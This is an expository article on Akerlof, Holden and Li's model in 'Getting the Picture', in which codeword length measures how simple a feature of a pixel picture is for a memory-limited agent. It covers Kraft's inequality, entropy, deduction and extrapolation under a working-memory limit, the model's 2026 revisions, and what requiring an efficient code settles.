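# Codeword length as a measure of how simple a feature is for an agent

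## What are features, codes and codewords?

Codeword length is a proposed measure of how simple a feature of a situation is for the agent thinking about it. For example, the black pixels in a five-by-five black and white grid might form a capital H. Someone who reads the Latin script can store the pattern as the single short label "H", while someone who has never met the script may have to store all twenty-five pixels one by one. Both have complete information about the grid, but by this measure the pattern is simpler for the reader, whose short label takes up less room in the mind.

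The proposal comes from three economists. Akerlof, Holden and Li (2024), in *Getting the Picture*, wanted to explain why people who hold all the facts they need still fail to see what follows from them. Their agent has a limited working memory, the store that holds whatever the agent is combining at the moment. Codewords fill that store. A codeword is a string of binary digits, such as 01101, that stands for a feature, and a shorter string leaves more room for other things. In their own example a board of five by ten pixels shows an H beside an I. An agent with a three-digit codeword for each letter stores the board in six units of memory, where fifty separate pixels would take fifty. (The three digits are a supposition for the sake of the example. Nobody measured them.)

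Akerlof, Holden and Li's *Getting the Picture* (2026), the March 2026 revision, rebuilds the model so that every feature the agent can think about takes up exactly one unit, and the agent cannot think about the others. The July revision, Akerlof, Holden and Li's *Getting the Picture* (July 2026), brings codes back as an extension that lets features be easier or harder to think about. Codeword length plays the largest role in the 2024 version.

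### Pictures and features

A picture is a full state of the agent's situation. In the basic model it is a grid of pixels, each black or white. The 2026 versions also allow other data, so an investor's income, capital gain and tax rates can serve as the pixels.

A feature is a set of possible pictures, and it applies if the actual picture is in the set. For example, "smiley face" is the set of all grids that depict a smiley face. Akerlof and colleagues compare features to events in probability theory, which occur if the true state lies in a given set. They count every proper, non-empty subset of the possible pictures as a feature. This excludes the empty set, which could never apply, and the set of all pictures, which would always apply and so carry no information.

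The smallest interesting case has two pixels side by side. There are four possible pictures: white-white, white-black, black-white and black-black. There are sixteen sets of these pictures, and fourteen features remain after removing the two excluded sets.

| Pictures in the set | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | "both pixels are white" |
| 2 | 6 | "the left pixel is white"; "the pixels match" |
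| 3 | 4 | "at least one pixel is white" |

Only some of these features have a natural name in English. For example, the set of every picture except black-white needs a clumsier phrase than "at least one pixel is white". Both are equally good features, because a feature is just a set, however natural or contrived it seems.

The number of features grows quickly with the number of pixels. Three pixels give 8 pictures and 254 features. A five-by-five grid gives 33,554,432 pictures, and the number of features has more than ten million digits. Human languages have words for only a tiny fraction of these features.

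### Codes, and why short codewords are scarce

A code, or encoding, gives each feature a binary string called its codeword. A codeword's length is the number of digits in it. No two features may share a codeword, since otherwise the agent could not tell from the string which feature it had stored. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls a code with this property non-singular.

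In the 2024 model, the requirement holds separately for each size of region, so the string 0 can mean "white" for a single pixel and something else for a pair. The memory limit counts only the digits of the codewords. Storing "H" uses three digits, and remembering that the H is on the left adds nothing to the count.

There are only 2^*k* binary strings of length *k*, so an agent cannot give every feature a short codeword. The two strings of length one (0 and 1), four of length two and eight of length three are exactly enough for the fourteen features in the two-pixel case. At most two of these features can have a one-digit codeword, and at least eight must have a codeword of three digits or more.

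Counting shows how many features must have long codewords, but not which ones. One agent might give 0 to "the pixels match" and 010 to "both pixels are white", while another might do the reverse. Both codes are valid because each assigns distinct strings to the features, but the two agents would disagree about which feature is simple.

In the July 2026 version, a code maps strings to features rather than features to strings, so several strings may stand for the same feature. Akerlof and colleagues treat these strings as different models of the feature, some more compact than others. Codewords can also have parts. In one example, the digits 11 stand for a square, the next three digits give its position and the last two give its size, so seven digits describe a particular square in a particular place. An agent with such a code can describe a great many features with a small vocabulary. Short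 strings are still just as scarce, because their number does not depend on how the agent composes them.

### Codewords in an unbroken row

Distinct codewords are enough if something else separates them. If the agent writes them one after another without gaps, the result can be ambiguous. Bédard gives an example with four symbols, where A has the codeword 10, B has 110, C has 1 and D has 0. The string 110 could then be read as B, as C followed by A, or as C twice followed by D.

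A prefix-free code avoids this. In such a code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader recognises each codeword at its last digit. With the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, the row 0111010110 can only be 0, 111, 0, 10, 110. The codewords sit at the ends of the branches of a tree:

```
start
├── 0        (codeword)
└── 1
    ├── 10       (codeword)
    └── 11
        ├── 110      (codeword)
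        └── 111      (codeword)
```

This convenience has a price, which is easy to see on the tree. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword may begin with 0, and half of all longer strings drop out. A two-digit codeword removes a quarter of them, and a three-digit codeword an eighth. Kraft's inequality puts a total on what an agent can spend in this way. If the codewords of a prefix-free code have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and so on, then

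2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + 2^(−ℓ₃) + … ≤ 1.

For the tree above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so the code has no room for a fifth codeword.

Bédard proves the inequality by reading each codeword as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The codeword 0 covers the fractions from 0 up to 1/2, 10 covers those from 1/2 up to 3/4, and in general a codeword of length ℓ covers a stretch of length 2^(−ℓ). Two stretches overlap only if one codeword begins the other. This never happens in a prefix-free code, so the lengths of the stretches add up to at most 1. Conversely, one can build a prefix-free code from any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality by taking the lengths from shortest to longest, giving each the next free place on the tree and ruling out every place beneath it.

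Leon Kraft proved the result in his master's thesis at MIT in 1949. According to TU Berlin's *Prefix Codes and Kraft's Inequality*, Brockway McMillan showed in 1956 that the same limit applies to every code whose unbroken rows of codewords can be read in only one way. An agent who needs such rows can therefore use a prefix-free code without making any codeword longer.

For the fourteen features of the two-pixel region, the difference is large. Distinct strings of one, two and three digits give a Kraft sum of 3, far over the limit of 1. A prefix-free code can give two features three digits and the other twelve four digits, which raises the plain average from about 2.4 digits to about 3.9. If the agent gives a favourite feature a one-digit codeword, that codeword uses half of the permitted sum. The lowest plain average is then 4.5 digits, with three of the other features given four digits and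 the remaining ten given five.

Akerlof and colleagues require only that codewords be distinct strings. In effect, they assume that the agent knows where each codeword ends without needing extra symbols to mark it. This makes their codewords shorter than a communications engineer would allow. The argument that short codewords are scarce holds with or without this assumption.

### Expected length and entropy

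If some features must have long codewords, an agent does best to give them to the features it seldom uses. The expected length of a code is its average codeword length, weighted by how often the agent uses each codeword. If feature *i* has frequency *pᵢ* and a codeword of length ℓᵢ, the expected length is the sum of *pᵢ*ℓᵢ over all features.

Suppose an agent looks at many pairs of pixels and needs only four of the fourteen features, the ones that each identify a single picture. Half of the pairs are white-white, a quarter are black-black, an eighth are white-black and an eighth are black-white.

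| Feature | Frequency | Codeword | Length | Frequency × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both white | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both black | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| white, then black | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | 0.375 |
| black, then white | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 0.375 |

The expected length is 1.75 binary digits, or bits. A fixed-length code would use 00, 01, 10 and 11, which amounts to storing the two pixels as they are, and would always take 2 bits. The agent uses fewer bits on average, but it needs three for each mixed pair, where the raw pixels would take two. *Coding Theory*, a chapter of an online course, does the same arithmetic with DNA letters. The string AACATACG takes 16 bits at two per letter, and 14 when the common letter A has a one-bit codeword.

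Can any code do better? Bédard answers by minimising the expected length subject to Kraft's inequality, pretending for the moment that lengths need not be whole numbers. The best length for a feature with frequency *p* turns out to be log₂(1/*p*): one digit for a frequency of 1/2, two for 1/4, three for 1/8. The resulting average is the entropy of the distribution,

H = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + …

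and no prefix-free code has an expected length below it. In the example the entropy is 1.75, so the code in the table is already as good as possible. Other frequencies fit less neatly. A feature with frequency 0.49 ought to have a codeword of about 1.03 digits, and the usual method of rounding up gives it two. The best prefix-free code never costs more than one bit above the entropy on average, as *Single-shot lossy compression* (2026) notes in setting out the standard bounds.

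Entropy is a lower bound on average codeword length only for codes that can be decoded when the codewords are strung together without separators. If an agent only needs the codewords to be distinct, it could give the four features the codewords 0, 1, 00 and 01, for an average of 1.25 bits, which is below their entropy of 1.75 bits. *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* (2012) covers such codes in general. Without the prefix condition, the average can fall below the entropy, though the saving per symbol usually shrinks toward zero for long messages. *Single-shot lossy compression* gives a lower bound of H − log₂(H + 1) − log₂ *e*, where H is the entropy and *e* is about 2.718. At an entropy of 100 bits, this allows a saving of about 8 bits. At 1.75 bits, the bound is negative and therefore gives no useful limit. Entropy is thus only a rough guide to the average codeword length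 for an agent that uses a few short codewords.

### A simple feature, a simple hypothesis and a short description

In *Getting the Picture*, codeword length is a property of features, which are one of several kinds of things people call simple. For example, the feature "all white" may have a one-digit codeword for some agent. This feature is only a set of pictures, so it is not a claim by itself.

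A hypothesis is a claim, for example that this board is all white, or that every board from a certain factory has a white border. Its length is the length of its full statement, which may include several codewords and some way of joining them. A hypothesis made of simple features can be long if it uses many of them, and a short hypothesis can be false.

The length of a whole body of data described with the help of a hypothesis is another separate quantity. For example, a board of fifty pixels might be white except for three black ones. The hypothesis "all white" is false but still useful, because the agent can store it and then list the exceptions. Six binary digits are enough to name any of fifty positions, so the three exceptions take eighteen digits, plus a few to say how many there are. The total is well under the fifty digits needed to record each pixel separately. With twenty exceptions,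 the list alone would take 120 digits, so using the same hypothesis would make the description longer than recording each pixel. Minimum description length, a rule from statistics for choosing between hypotheses, compares the total length of each hypothesis plus the data described with its help.

### Whose simplicity?

The four-feature code depended on how often the agent met each pair. A second agent might see white-black in half of its pictures, black-white in a quarter, and white-white and black-black in an eighth each. Its best code gives the one-digit codeword to white-black and a three-digit codeword to white-white. With the first agent's code, it would need an average of 2.625 bits per picture, more than the 2 bits needed to store the raw pixels. "Both white" is therefore simple for the first agent and complex for the second, even though it is the same set of pictures for both.

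Akerlof and colleagues write that whether a feature is simple "depends, of course, on how the agent encodes it". Algorithmic information theory also measures simplicity by length, but in a way meant to depend less on the agent. It defines the complexity of an object as, roughly, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Bédard calls this measure universal because any universal computer gives roughly the same result. If simplicity does depend on the agent, two people who both prefer the simpler of two explanations may prefer different ones without either being mistaken.

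## How does codeword length limit what an agent can work out?

An agent can know the colour of every pixel and still not know what a picture shows, because it can only combine facts that fit in its working memory together. The longer the facts' codewords, the fewer facts it can combine at once. The May 2024 version of *Getting the Picture*, by Akerlof and colleagues, models this limit in two variants. In one, the agent accepts only what follows with certainty from the facts in its working memory. In the other, it also accepts guesses that fit those facts well enough.

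### Deduction

The agent starts knowing the colour of every pixel and nothing about larger regions. Its knowledge is a list of codewords, each attached to a region of the picture. The list can grow without limit. Akerlof and colleagues compare the list to a computer's hard drive and working memory to its RAM.

At each step, the agent copies some codewords from its knowledge into working memory. It draws every conclusion that follows from them and adds these conclusions to its knowledge for use in later steps. For example, an agent looking at a two-by-two picture might load "the number of white pixels is even" and "the number of white pixels is prime". Of the sixteen possible pictures, eight have an even number of white pixels and ten have a prime number. The six pictures in both sets all have exactly two white pixels, so the agent concludes that there are two. In general, a feature follows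 from the codewords in working memory if it applies to every picture consistent with all of them.

The limit on this process is

length(W) ≤ L,

where W is the set of codewords in working memory, length(W) is their total number of digits and L is the agent's working memory capacity. Because of this limit, Akerlof and colleagues describe features with shorter (longer) codewords as "simpler (more complex) for the agent". The agent has no other weakness as a reasoner. It never overlooks a consequence of what it has in mind.

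Akerlof and colleagues also require the code to be efficient, meaning that no other code makes some codeword shorter and none longer. "White" and "black", the only two features of a single pixel, therefore have one-digit codewords, so L is also the number of raw pixels the agent can hold at once.

Akerlof and colleagues ask only whether some sequence of steps would lead to the conclusion, and do not try to predict which codewords the agent will load. An agent could pick the best sequence only if it knew in advance where each one ended, but they assume that the agent begins with no understanding of the picture beyond its pixels.

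### How much capacity is enough?

Their Proposition 1 describes what an agent can deduce about a picture of M by N pixels:

- If L is at least M × N, the agent can deduce everything in one step, because it can load every pixel at once.
- If L is 1, the agent can never put two facts together, so it learns nothing new.
- If L is somewhere in between, there are pictures and codes for which the agent can deduce something but not everything, and some conclusions take more than one step.

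When L = 1, everything the agent deduces already follows from a single pixel, as Akerlof and colleagues correctly state in the March 2026 version. In the 2024 wording, which is slightly too strong, every codeword the agent deduces is equivalent to one it already knew. But from "the left pixel is white" the agent can deduce "at least one pixel is white", which is weaker and so not equivalent.

Suppose that L = 2 and an agent is looking at a two-by-two grid of white pixels. It can't load all four pixels at once, but it can load the two on the left and deduce that the left column is all white, then do the same on the right. Whether it can then deduce that the whole grid is white depends on the length of the codeword for an all-white column.

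| Step | What the agent loads | Units if the column codeword has one digit | Units if it has two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the two left pixels | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | the two right pixels | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | "all white" for the left column and for the right column | 2 | 4 |

With a one-digit codeword, the agent deduces in step 3 that the whole grid is white. If the codeword has two digits, step 3 needs four units, as many as the raw pixels would have needed, so the agent can't carry it out.

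The agent may be able to get round the obstacle by using rows instead of columns, if an all-white row has a one-digit codeword. It could also succeed if the two one-digit codewords for the whole grid stood for "the left column is white" and "the right column is white", though Akerlof and colleagues do not discuss this route. If the code offers no such route, the agent knows that each column and each row is white, but it can't conclude that the grid is white.

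In steps 1 and 2, the agent replaces several codewords with one that carries the information it needs. Akerlof and colleagues call this chunking, a term from psychology. Chunking only helps if the new codeword is shorter than the combined length of those it replaces. Two pixels take two units, so replacing them with a two-digit codeword doesn't shorten anything.

### Measuring a line

Chunking can save far more than this in larger pictures. Suppose the agent must find a horizontal black line surrounded by white pixels and determine its length. If the line has *n* pixels, the agent could load it and the pixels around it, which together fill three rows and *n* + 2 columns. This takes 3(*n* + 2) units, which is 15 for a line of three pixels and 306 for a line of a hundred.

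Akerlof and colleagues describe a less demanding method, which uses codewords for partial lines. A partial line of length *n* is a column of white pixels followed by *n* columns of the line, each with a black pixel between two white ones. If each of these codewords has one digit, the agent can measure a line of three pixels as follows.

| What the agent loads | Units | What it deduces |
|---|---|---|
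| a white column and the first column of the line | 6 | partial line of length 1 |
| that codeword and the next three pixels | 4 | partial line of length 2 |
| that codeword and the next three pixels | 4 | partial line of length 3 |
| that codeword and a closing white column | 4 | complete line of length 3 |

The agent never needs more than six units, however long the line is. The codewords for partial lines can be longer than one digit. If they have *k* digits, every step after the first takes *k* + 3 units, so three-digit codewords would also keep the agent within six units. With ten-digit codewords, the agent would need thirteen units, which is still fewer than the raw pixels of any line longer than two would take.

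The memory required stays fixed because each size of region has its own code. Partial lines of different lengths occupy regions of different sizes, so they can all share the codeword 0. Akerlof and colleagues note that with a single code for all sizes, each partial line would need its own codeword, and the memory required would grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*. It would still be small. There are 126 binary strings of six digits or fewer, enough for the two pixel colours and a hundred partial lines, so nine units would be enough for a line of a hundred pixels.

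The same codewords would be of little use to an agent whose task was to recognise letters. Which codewords are worth making short depends on the task.

### Extrapolation and fit

Sometimes an agent can't reach a conclusion by deduction, either because it has too little working memory or because it can't see all of the pixels. Akerlof and colleagues therefore let it extrapolate. The agent takes a candidate codeword, *c*, and checks its fit with the facts in working memory. Fit is a ratio:

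fit = (number of pictures consistent with both W and *c*) ÷ (number of pictures consistent with W).

If the candidate concerns only part of the picture, the agent counts the possible states of that part instead. It adds the candidate to its knowledge if the fit is at least α, and drops a previously accepted codeword if its fit is β or less. Both thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and α is higher. The fit counts as zero if no picture is consistent with the facts in mind, which can happen because earlier guesses may be wrong. Deduction is the special case in which the agent accepts only candidates with a fit of 1.

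In one example, the agent has loaded twenty-two of a picture's twenty-four pixels. The other two could each be black or white, so four pictures are consistent with the loaded pixels. One shows a horizontal line and another shows a different pattern. Both have a fit of 1/4, although only the line is in the actual picture.

The agent must also make room for the candidate itself:

length(W) + length(*c*) ≤ L.

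Here the length of a conclusion matters from the start, whereas in the deduction variant a conclusion took up no room until the agent used it. Continuing the example with invented numbers, suppose that L = 24, the codeword for the line has two digits and the codeword for the other pattern has five. The agent can check the line against all twenty-two pixels. To check the other pattern, it must leave out three of them, so five pixels are open and thirty-two pictures are possible. If the five-digit codeword stands for exactly one picture, its fit falls to 1/32. An agent with α = 1/5 accepts the line and rejects the other pattern.

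If the two codewords swapped lengths, the agent would accept the pattern that isn't there, even though the pixels would be the same. A long codeword puts a candidate at a disadvantage, whether or not the candidate is true, because the agent has to judge it on less evidence.

Codeword length can also lead an agent to choose between interpretations when no amount of evidence would decide between them. The Necker cube is a flat drawing of twelve lines that most people see as a cube. The lines are equally consistent with a flat figure, so a purely deductive agent would never decide between the two. Akerlof and colleagues suggest that an agent might extrapolate to "cube" because it has a short codeword for a cube.

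### Which codewords stay in mind?

So far nothing determines what the agent loads when it tests a candidate. Akerlof and colleagues add one restriction, which relies on a measure they call usefulness. A codeword is useful for a region if it rules out many of the region's possible states:

usefulness = 1 − (log₂ Z) ÷ (number of pixels in the region),

where Z is the number of states that the codeword leaves open. Usefulness is 0 if the codeword rules out nothing and 1 if it leaves a single state. In a column of three pixels, for example, the colour of one pixel leaves four of the eight possible states and has a usefulness of 1/3. "The colours alternate" leaves only two states and has a usefulness of 2/3.

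Assumption 1 restricts which known codewords an agent can load while testing a candidate. Whenever the agent loads one, it must also load any other that is at least as useful and at least as short, and strictly better in one of these respects. Short, useful codewords are therefore hard to avoid loading. For example, someone who has recognised a smiley face will find it hard to look at the upper half without thinking of eyes.

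Under this assumption, an agent that extrapolates can reach conclusions that depend on where it started, go back and forth between conclusions, and hold conclusions that contradict each other (Proposition 3). Akerlof and colleagues illustrate all three with the rabbit-duck figure, a drawing that people see as either a rabbit or a duck. The two long shapes on the left are the rabbit's ears or the duck's bill.

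An agent's interpretation can be path-dependent, meaning that it depends on where the agent starts. In the duck-rabbit drawing, an agent that starts on the right-hand side, which looks more like a rabbit, may extrapolate to "rabbit". If that codeword is short and useful, the agent keeps it in mind when it turns to the left-hand side, and interprets the long shapes there as ears. "Rabbit" and "rabbit's ears" then support each other, because the agent has one in mind whenever it reconsiders the other. An agent that starts on the left may settle on "duck" in the same way. Akerlof and colleagues call the supporting codewords mental scaffolding.

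The proof uses a column of three pixels coloured black, black and white. The agent has one-digit codewords for "the colours alternate" and "all three colours are the same", both of which are false. It accepts almost any candidate (α = 0.01) and rejects only those that the loaded facts rule out completely (β = 0). With L = 2, it has room for the candidate and one fact. If it loads the white pixel, both false candidates have a fit of 1/4, so it accepts whichever it tries first.

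Suppose it accepts "the colours alternate". This is now the most useful one-digit codeword it has, so whenever it tests "all the same" against a fact, the fact must be "the colours alternate", and the fit is zero. The two black pixels together would refute the alternating pattern, and the agent knows the colour of both. But it can't hold both pixels and the candidate in two units of memory, so it never finds its mistake. (The proof takes for granted that the agent tests each candidate against at least one fact. Against no facts at all, "all the same" would have a fit of 2/8 and the agent would accept it.)

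The agent may also cycle between interpretations. If some details on the left-hand side lead it to drop "rabbit's ears", "rabbit" loses its support, and the agent may drop that too and extrapolate to "duck". If "duck's head" is equally unstable, the reverse process can take the agent back to "rabbit".

The proof uses only two pixels, a black one above a white one, and an agent with the demanding thresholds α = 1 and β = 0.99. The agent tests the codeword "the bottom pixel is white" against the bottom pixel, finds a fit of 1 and accepts it. It then tests the same codeword against the top pixel, which is irrelevant to whether the codeword is true. Akerlof and colleagues give this fit as 0, though their formula gives 1/2. Either value is below β, so the agent drops a true codeword and can accept it again at the next step.

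**Patchwork.** The agent may see a duck's bill on the left and a rabbit's head on the right without any idea of the whole. The two parts don't go together, but the agent can notice this only if it has enough of the relevant facts in mind at once.

Codeword length matters most directly in the proof that an agent can keep contradictory beliefs forever. The picture is again a black pixel above a white one. "Exactly one pixel is white" and "the pixels match" have two-digit codewords, and L = 3. The agent tests each of them against the white pixel, finds a fit of 1/2 and accepts both. They contradict each other, but testing one against the other would take four units, more than L allows. The facts short enough to test against them, such as "at least one pixel is white", are compatible with both, so the agent keeps both forever.

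Proposition 3 covers only the existence of pictures and codes with these effects, not how common they are. Akerlof and colleagues also leave open what the rabbit-duck figure really depicts. If it depicts only a rabbit, the agent who sees a duck is wrong. If it depicts neither animal, both agents are wrong, and if it depicts both, each agent is partly right.

### What changed in 2026

In the 2026 versions, Akerlof and colleagues kept the step-by-step reasoning but counted features instead of digits. In March, they still called the limit working memory, but explained that their use of the term also covered unconscious processing, whereas cognitive scientists use it for a conscious system. By 14 July, they had renamed it processing capacity.

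In the basic model of the late July version, Akerlof and colleagues let the agent draw on at most L facts at once, and they use "concepts" to mean the features it can think about. In the two-by-two example, the agent could use "the left column is all white" only if it were a concept, in which case it would count as one unit toward the limit.

The main example in July is an imaginary investor, Mr Green, who must decide in which year to sell an asset. He needs ten facts to work out that he will owe $100,000 in tax this year if he sells now. With a capacity of five, he can do this in four steps. If he has three more concepts, such as "the amount subject to the minimum tax", a capacity of three is enough, but he needs seven steps.

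Counting facts gives the exact number of steps an argument needs. Suppose that every feature is a concept and that a conclusion rests on at least *s* of the agent's initial facts. At a capacity of L, each step replaces up to L facts with one, reducing their number by at most L − 1. The agent therefore needs (*s* − 1) ÷ (L − 1) steps, rounded up, and never fewer than one. Mr Green's final decision rests on eleven facts, so it takes one step at a capacity of eleven, three at a capacity of five and ten at a capacity of two. This result has no direct counterpart in the 2024 model, where only two features of each size of region can have one-digit codewords and the rest need longer ones.

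The measure of fit changed as well. The new fit compares how common a feature is among the pictures consistent with the facts in mind (a share *p*) with how common it is among all pictures (a share *q*):

fit = 1 − log(1/*p*) ÷ log(1/*q*).

In the example where the agent has twenty-two of twenty-four pixels in mind, a candidate that describes exactly one picture had a fit of 1/4 under the old measure. Its fit is now 1 − 2/24, or about 0.92, because the facts have already confirmed most of it. The fit of "The last pixel is white" falls from 1/2 to 0 because the other pixels are no evidence for it. A candidate that the agent tests against no facts also has a fit of 0, so it can no longer pass as it could in 2024.

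The assumption about what stays in mind still uses usefulness, now called "power", but no longer uses codeword length. Akerlof and colleagues show that path dependence can still occur, using the example of a voter, Mr Judge, who knows two good and two bad traits of a politician with seven traits. The politician is a "good egg" if at most two traits are bad and a "bad egg" if at most two are good. With a capacity of two and a threshold of 1/2, Mr Judge can reach either verdict, each with a fit of 0.53. Once he has decided on "good egg", this verdict narrows down the possibilities more than any two traits do, so he can't consider the bad traits without also having the verdict in mind. Cycling can also still occur if he is willing to drop verdicts that fit badly.

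In the July extension with codes, the codewords of the facts an agent has in mind can have a total length of at most L. Akerlof and colleagues present this as a finer-grained approach than simply dividing concepts from non-concepts. They prove no results about it and do not explain why they took codeword length out of the basic model.

| | May 2024 | July 2026, basic model | July 2026, extension |
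|---|---|---|---|
| What fills the capacity? | digits of codewords | number of facts | digits of codewords |
| Does a candidate under test take up room? | yes | no | no |
| Must the code be efficient? | yes | there is no code | no such requirement |
| Cost of an H beside an I | six units, with three-digit codewords | two units | depends on the code |

Proposition 1, chunking and the three-step deduction of an all-white grid all carry over to the new model, but the claim that simplicity comes in degrees does not. In the basic model of July 2026, a feature is either a concept or inaccessible to the agent, so the agent can't find one concept simpler than another.

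Whether an agent can go on believing two directly opposed things also depends on the formulation. In the older one, from 2024, it could do so simply because both had long codewords. But in July, Akerlof and colleagues proved that an agent with capacity L can resolve any contradiction among at most L + 1 of its conclusions. Even an agent with a capacity of one can therefore discover that two of its conclusions clash. An agent can still miss larger contradictions. For example, one with a capacity of two may believe that suit 1 is better than suit 2, suit 2 better than suit 3, suit 3 better than suit 4 and suit 4 better than suit 1.

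The same is true of the advantage that short candidates have at equal fit. It exists in the 2024 model because the candidate and the evidence have to share a limited space. Even the July extension does not restore it, because only the facts count towards the limit there. A short codeword would make it easier for an agent to reason from a feature, but not to accept it.

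## What does requiring an efficient code settle?

In the 2024 model, Akerlof and colleagues treat the code as an endowment. They require only that its codewords be distinct and that it be efficient, meaning that no alternative code makes every codeword at least as short and some codeword strictly shorter. This has the same form as Pareto efficiency in economics, where no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Here the scarce good is short strings, since each can encode only one feature.

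Whether a code is efficient does not depend on how often the agent uses a feature, on the task, or on whether the feature applies to the actual picture.

Akerlof and colleagues draw only one conclusion from requiring an efficient code, that the two pixel colours have one-digit codewords. This relies on the unstated convention that every codeword has at least one digit. *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* counts the empty string, which has no digits, as a possible codeword. If the agent could use it, an efficient code could give "white" no digits and "black" one, and the agent could then hold any number of white pixels without using any digits. The other consequences of efficiency are not in their paper, but one can derive them by counting strings.

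### One list of lengths

An efficient code must use every string shorter than its longest codeword. Suppose a code leaves the string 10 unused and gives some feature the codeword 0110. Replacing 0110 with 10 shortens one codeword and lengthens none, so the code is not efficient.

Conversely, a code is efficient if it uses every string shorter than its longest codeword. Its codewords then have the smallest total length possible for that number of features, so no alternative can shorten one codeword without lengthening another.

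*Improved Bounds on Lossless Source Coding and Guessing Moments via Rényi Measures* (2018) calls such codes compact. It uses "efficient" differently, for codes in which an item with a shorter codeword is always at least as probable as an item with a longer one. It calls a code optimal if it is both compact and efficient. In these terms, Akerlof and colleagues require only that a code be compact.

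Now list the features from the shortest codeword to the longest, with ties in any order. The feature in *r*-th place has a codeword of length

⌊log₂(*r* + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The first two features have one digit, the next four have two and the next eight have three. (*Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* has ⌊log₂ *r*⌋ instead, because the empty string takes first place.)

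In every region, as in the two-pixel one, the features use all the strings of the greatest length. A region of *N* pixels has 2^*N* pictures and 2^(2^*N*) − 2 features, which is the number of binary strings with between one digit and 2^*N* − 1 digits. The longest codeword therefore has one digit fewer than there are pictures.

| Pixels | Pictures | Features | Longest codeword | Average codeword |
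|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 254 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,534 | 15 | 14.0 |

### 45,045 ways to assign them

If two features exchange codewords, the code still uses the same strings, so it is still efficient. The same is true of any reshuffling, however thorough. The fourteen features of the two-pixel region therefore have 14! efficient codes, about 87 billion. Many of these differ only in exchanges between codewords of the same length, which make no difference to working memory. The number of ways to assign the lengths themselves is

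14! ÷ (2! × 4! × 8!) = 45,045.

"At least one pixel is white" has a one-digit codeword in 6,435 of these assignments and a three-digit codeword in 25,740. The figures are the same for each of the other thirteen features, whether or not English has a natural phrase for it. For any efficient code that makes "the pixels match" simpler than "both pixels are white", there is another that reverses their order, so efficiency alone never makes one feature of a region simpler than another.

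Requiring an efficient code determines how many features are simple. A two-by-two region has 65,534 features, with codewords of one to fifteen digits, and just over half of them (32,768) have the full fifteen. If L = 3, only fourteen features, about one in 4,700, have codewords that fit in working memory. The agent can still deduce other features from the pixels, but it can't load their codewords as premises for a later step or, if it extrapolates, test them as candidates. To test a candidate against at least one fact, the agent needs one whose codeword has two digits or fewer, and only six features have codewords that short. These counts are the same for every efficient code, but the number of ways to assign the lengths to features has more than 39,000 decimal digits.

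Some efficient codes are very bad. An efficient code for the two-by-two region could give a fifteen-digit codeword to each of the sixteen features that identify a single picture, although the agent could convey the same information with four one-digit pixel codewords. In a five-by-five grid, the codeword for a particular picture of a capital H could have 33,554,431 digits, although twenty-five pixels are enough to identify it. These codes are still efficient because shortening their long codewords would mean lengthening others.

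Codeword length can overstate how many digits an agent with such a code needs to hold a feature, because the agent would do better to think about the pixels. Akerlof and colleagues call two codewords equivalent if they restrict the whole picture in the same way, even if they describe different regions. "The left pixel is white" might have a three-digit codeword as a feature of a pair, but the agent can hold the same information in one digit, as the colour of the left pixel. Similarly, it can hold any complete description of the pair in two digits.

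These two shortcuts put an upper limit on the codeword length the agent needs to hold each of eight of the fourteen features in mind, whatever the code. The four features that rule out only one picture, such as "at least one pixel is white", have no shortcut. Combining facts can only rule out more pictures, so the agent cannot build such a feature from other facts and needs exactly the length of the feature's own codeword to hold it in mind.

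### Prefix-free codes

Requiring efficiency settles less if codewords must be readable when written in a row without separators. A prefix-free code is undominated if no other prefix-free code makes some codeword shorter and none longer. For two or more features, a prefix-free code is undominated exactly when its Kraft sum, which Kraft's inequality limits to at most 1, equals 1.

First suppose the sum is 1. Then the code is undominated, because shortening one codeword without lengthening another would raise the sum above 1, which is impossible for a prefix-free code.

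Now suppose the sum is less than 1, and let *m* be the length of the longest codeword. Every term in the sum is a whole multiple of 2^(−*m*), so the sum is at least 2^(−*m*) below 1. Removing one digit from a longest codeword raises the sum by 2^(−*m*), so the new lengths still satisfy the inequality. By the converse of Kraft's inequality, some prefix-free code has these lengths, and it dominates the original.

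The two earlier prefix-free codes for the fourteen features of the two-pixel region, with plain averages of about 3.9 and 4.5 digits, are both undominated. At the extreme, the lengths could be 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, then 13 and 13. In all, 510 lists of fourteen lengths have a Kraft sum of 1, whereas the 2024 requirement allows only one.

So requiring an efficient code also leaves open how many features are simple. In the two-by-two case with L = 3, a prefix-free code can give at most seven features codewords that fit in working memory, because it has to leave room for the other features' codewords. (*Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* uses the same arrangement in general, with 2^*k* − 1 codewords of length *k*.) Another undominated code gives two features fifteen digits and the remaining 65,532 sixteen, so the agent could not load any of them.

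A code can also be wasteful by one standard but not by the other. In their July 2026 extension, Akerlof and colleagues build seven-digit codewords from a shape, a position and a size. If every combination of digits stands for a different feature, there are 128 codewords. This code fails the 2024 requirement because it leaves all 126 shorter strings unused. An efficient code by that standard would average about 5.1 digits for 128 features. But the seven-digit code is also prefix-free and has a Kraft sum of 1, so no other prefix-free code dominates it. Akerlof and colleagues write that an agent can build codewords from parts "at no cost in codeword length" if the possible pictures have regularities. For this code, that claim holds under the prefix-free standard but not under their own 2024 requirement. They state no efficiency requirement in the July version.

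### A code as a set of weights

In an undominated prefix-free code, a codeword of length ℓ contributes 2^(−ℓ) to the Kraft sum. These contributions are positive and add up to 1, so they could be probabilities. If the agent used each feature with frequency 2^(−ℓ), the code's expected length would equal the entropy of those frequencies. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) gives the standard result that no prefix-free code can have an expected length below the entropy. Every undominated prefix-free code is therefore optimal for some set of frequencies.

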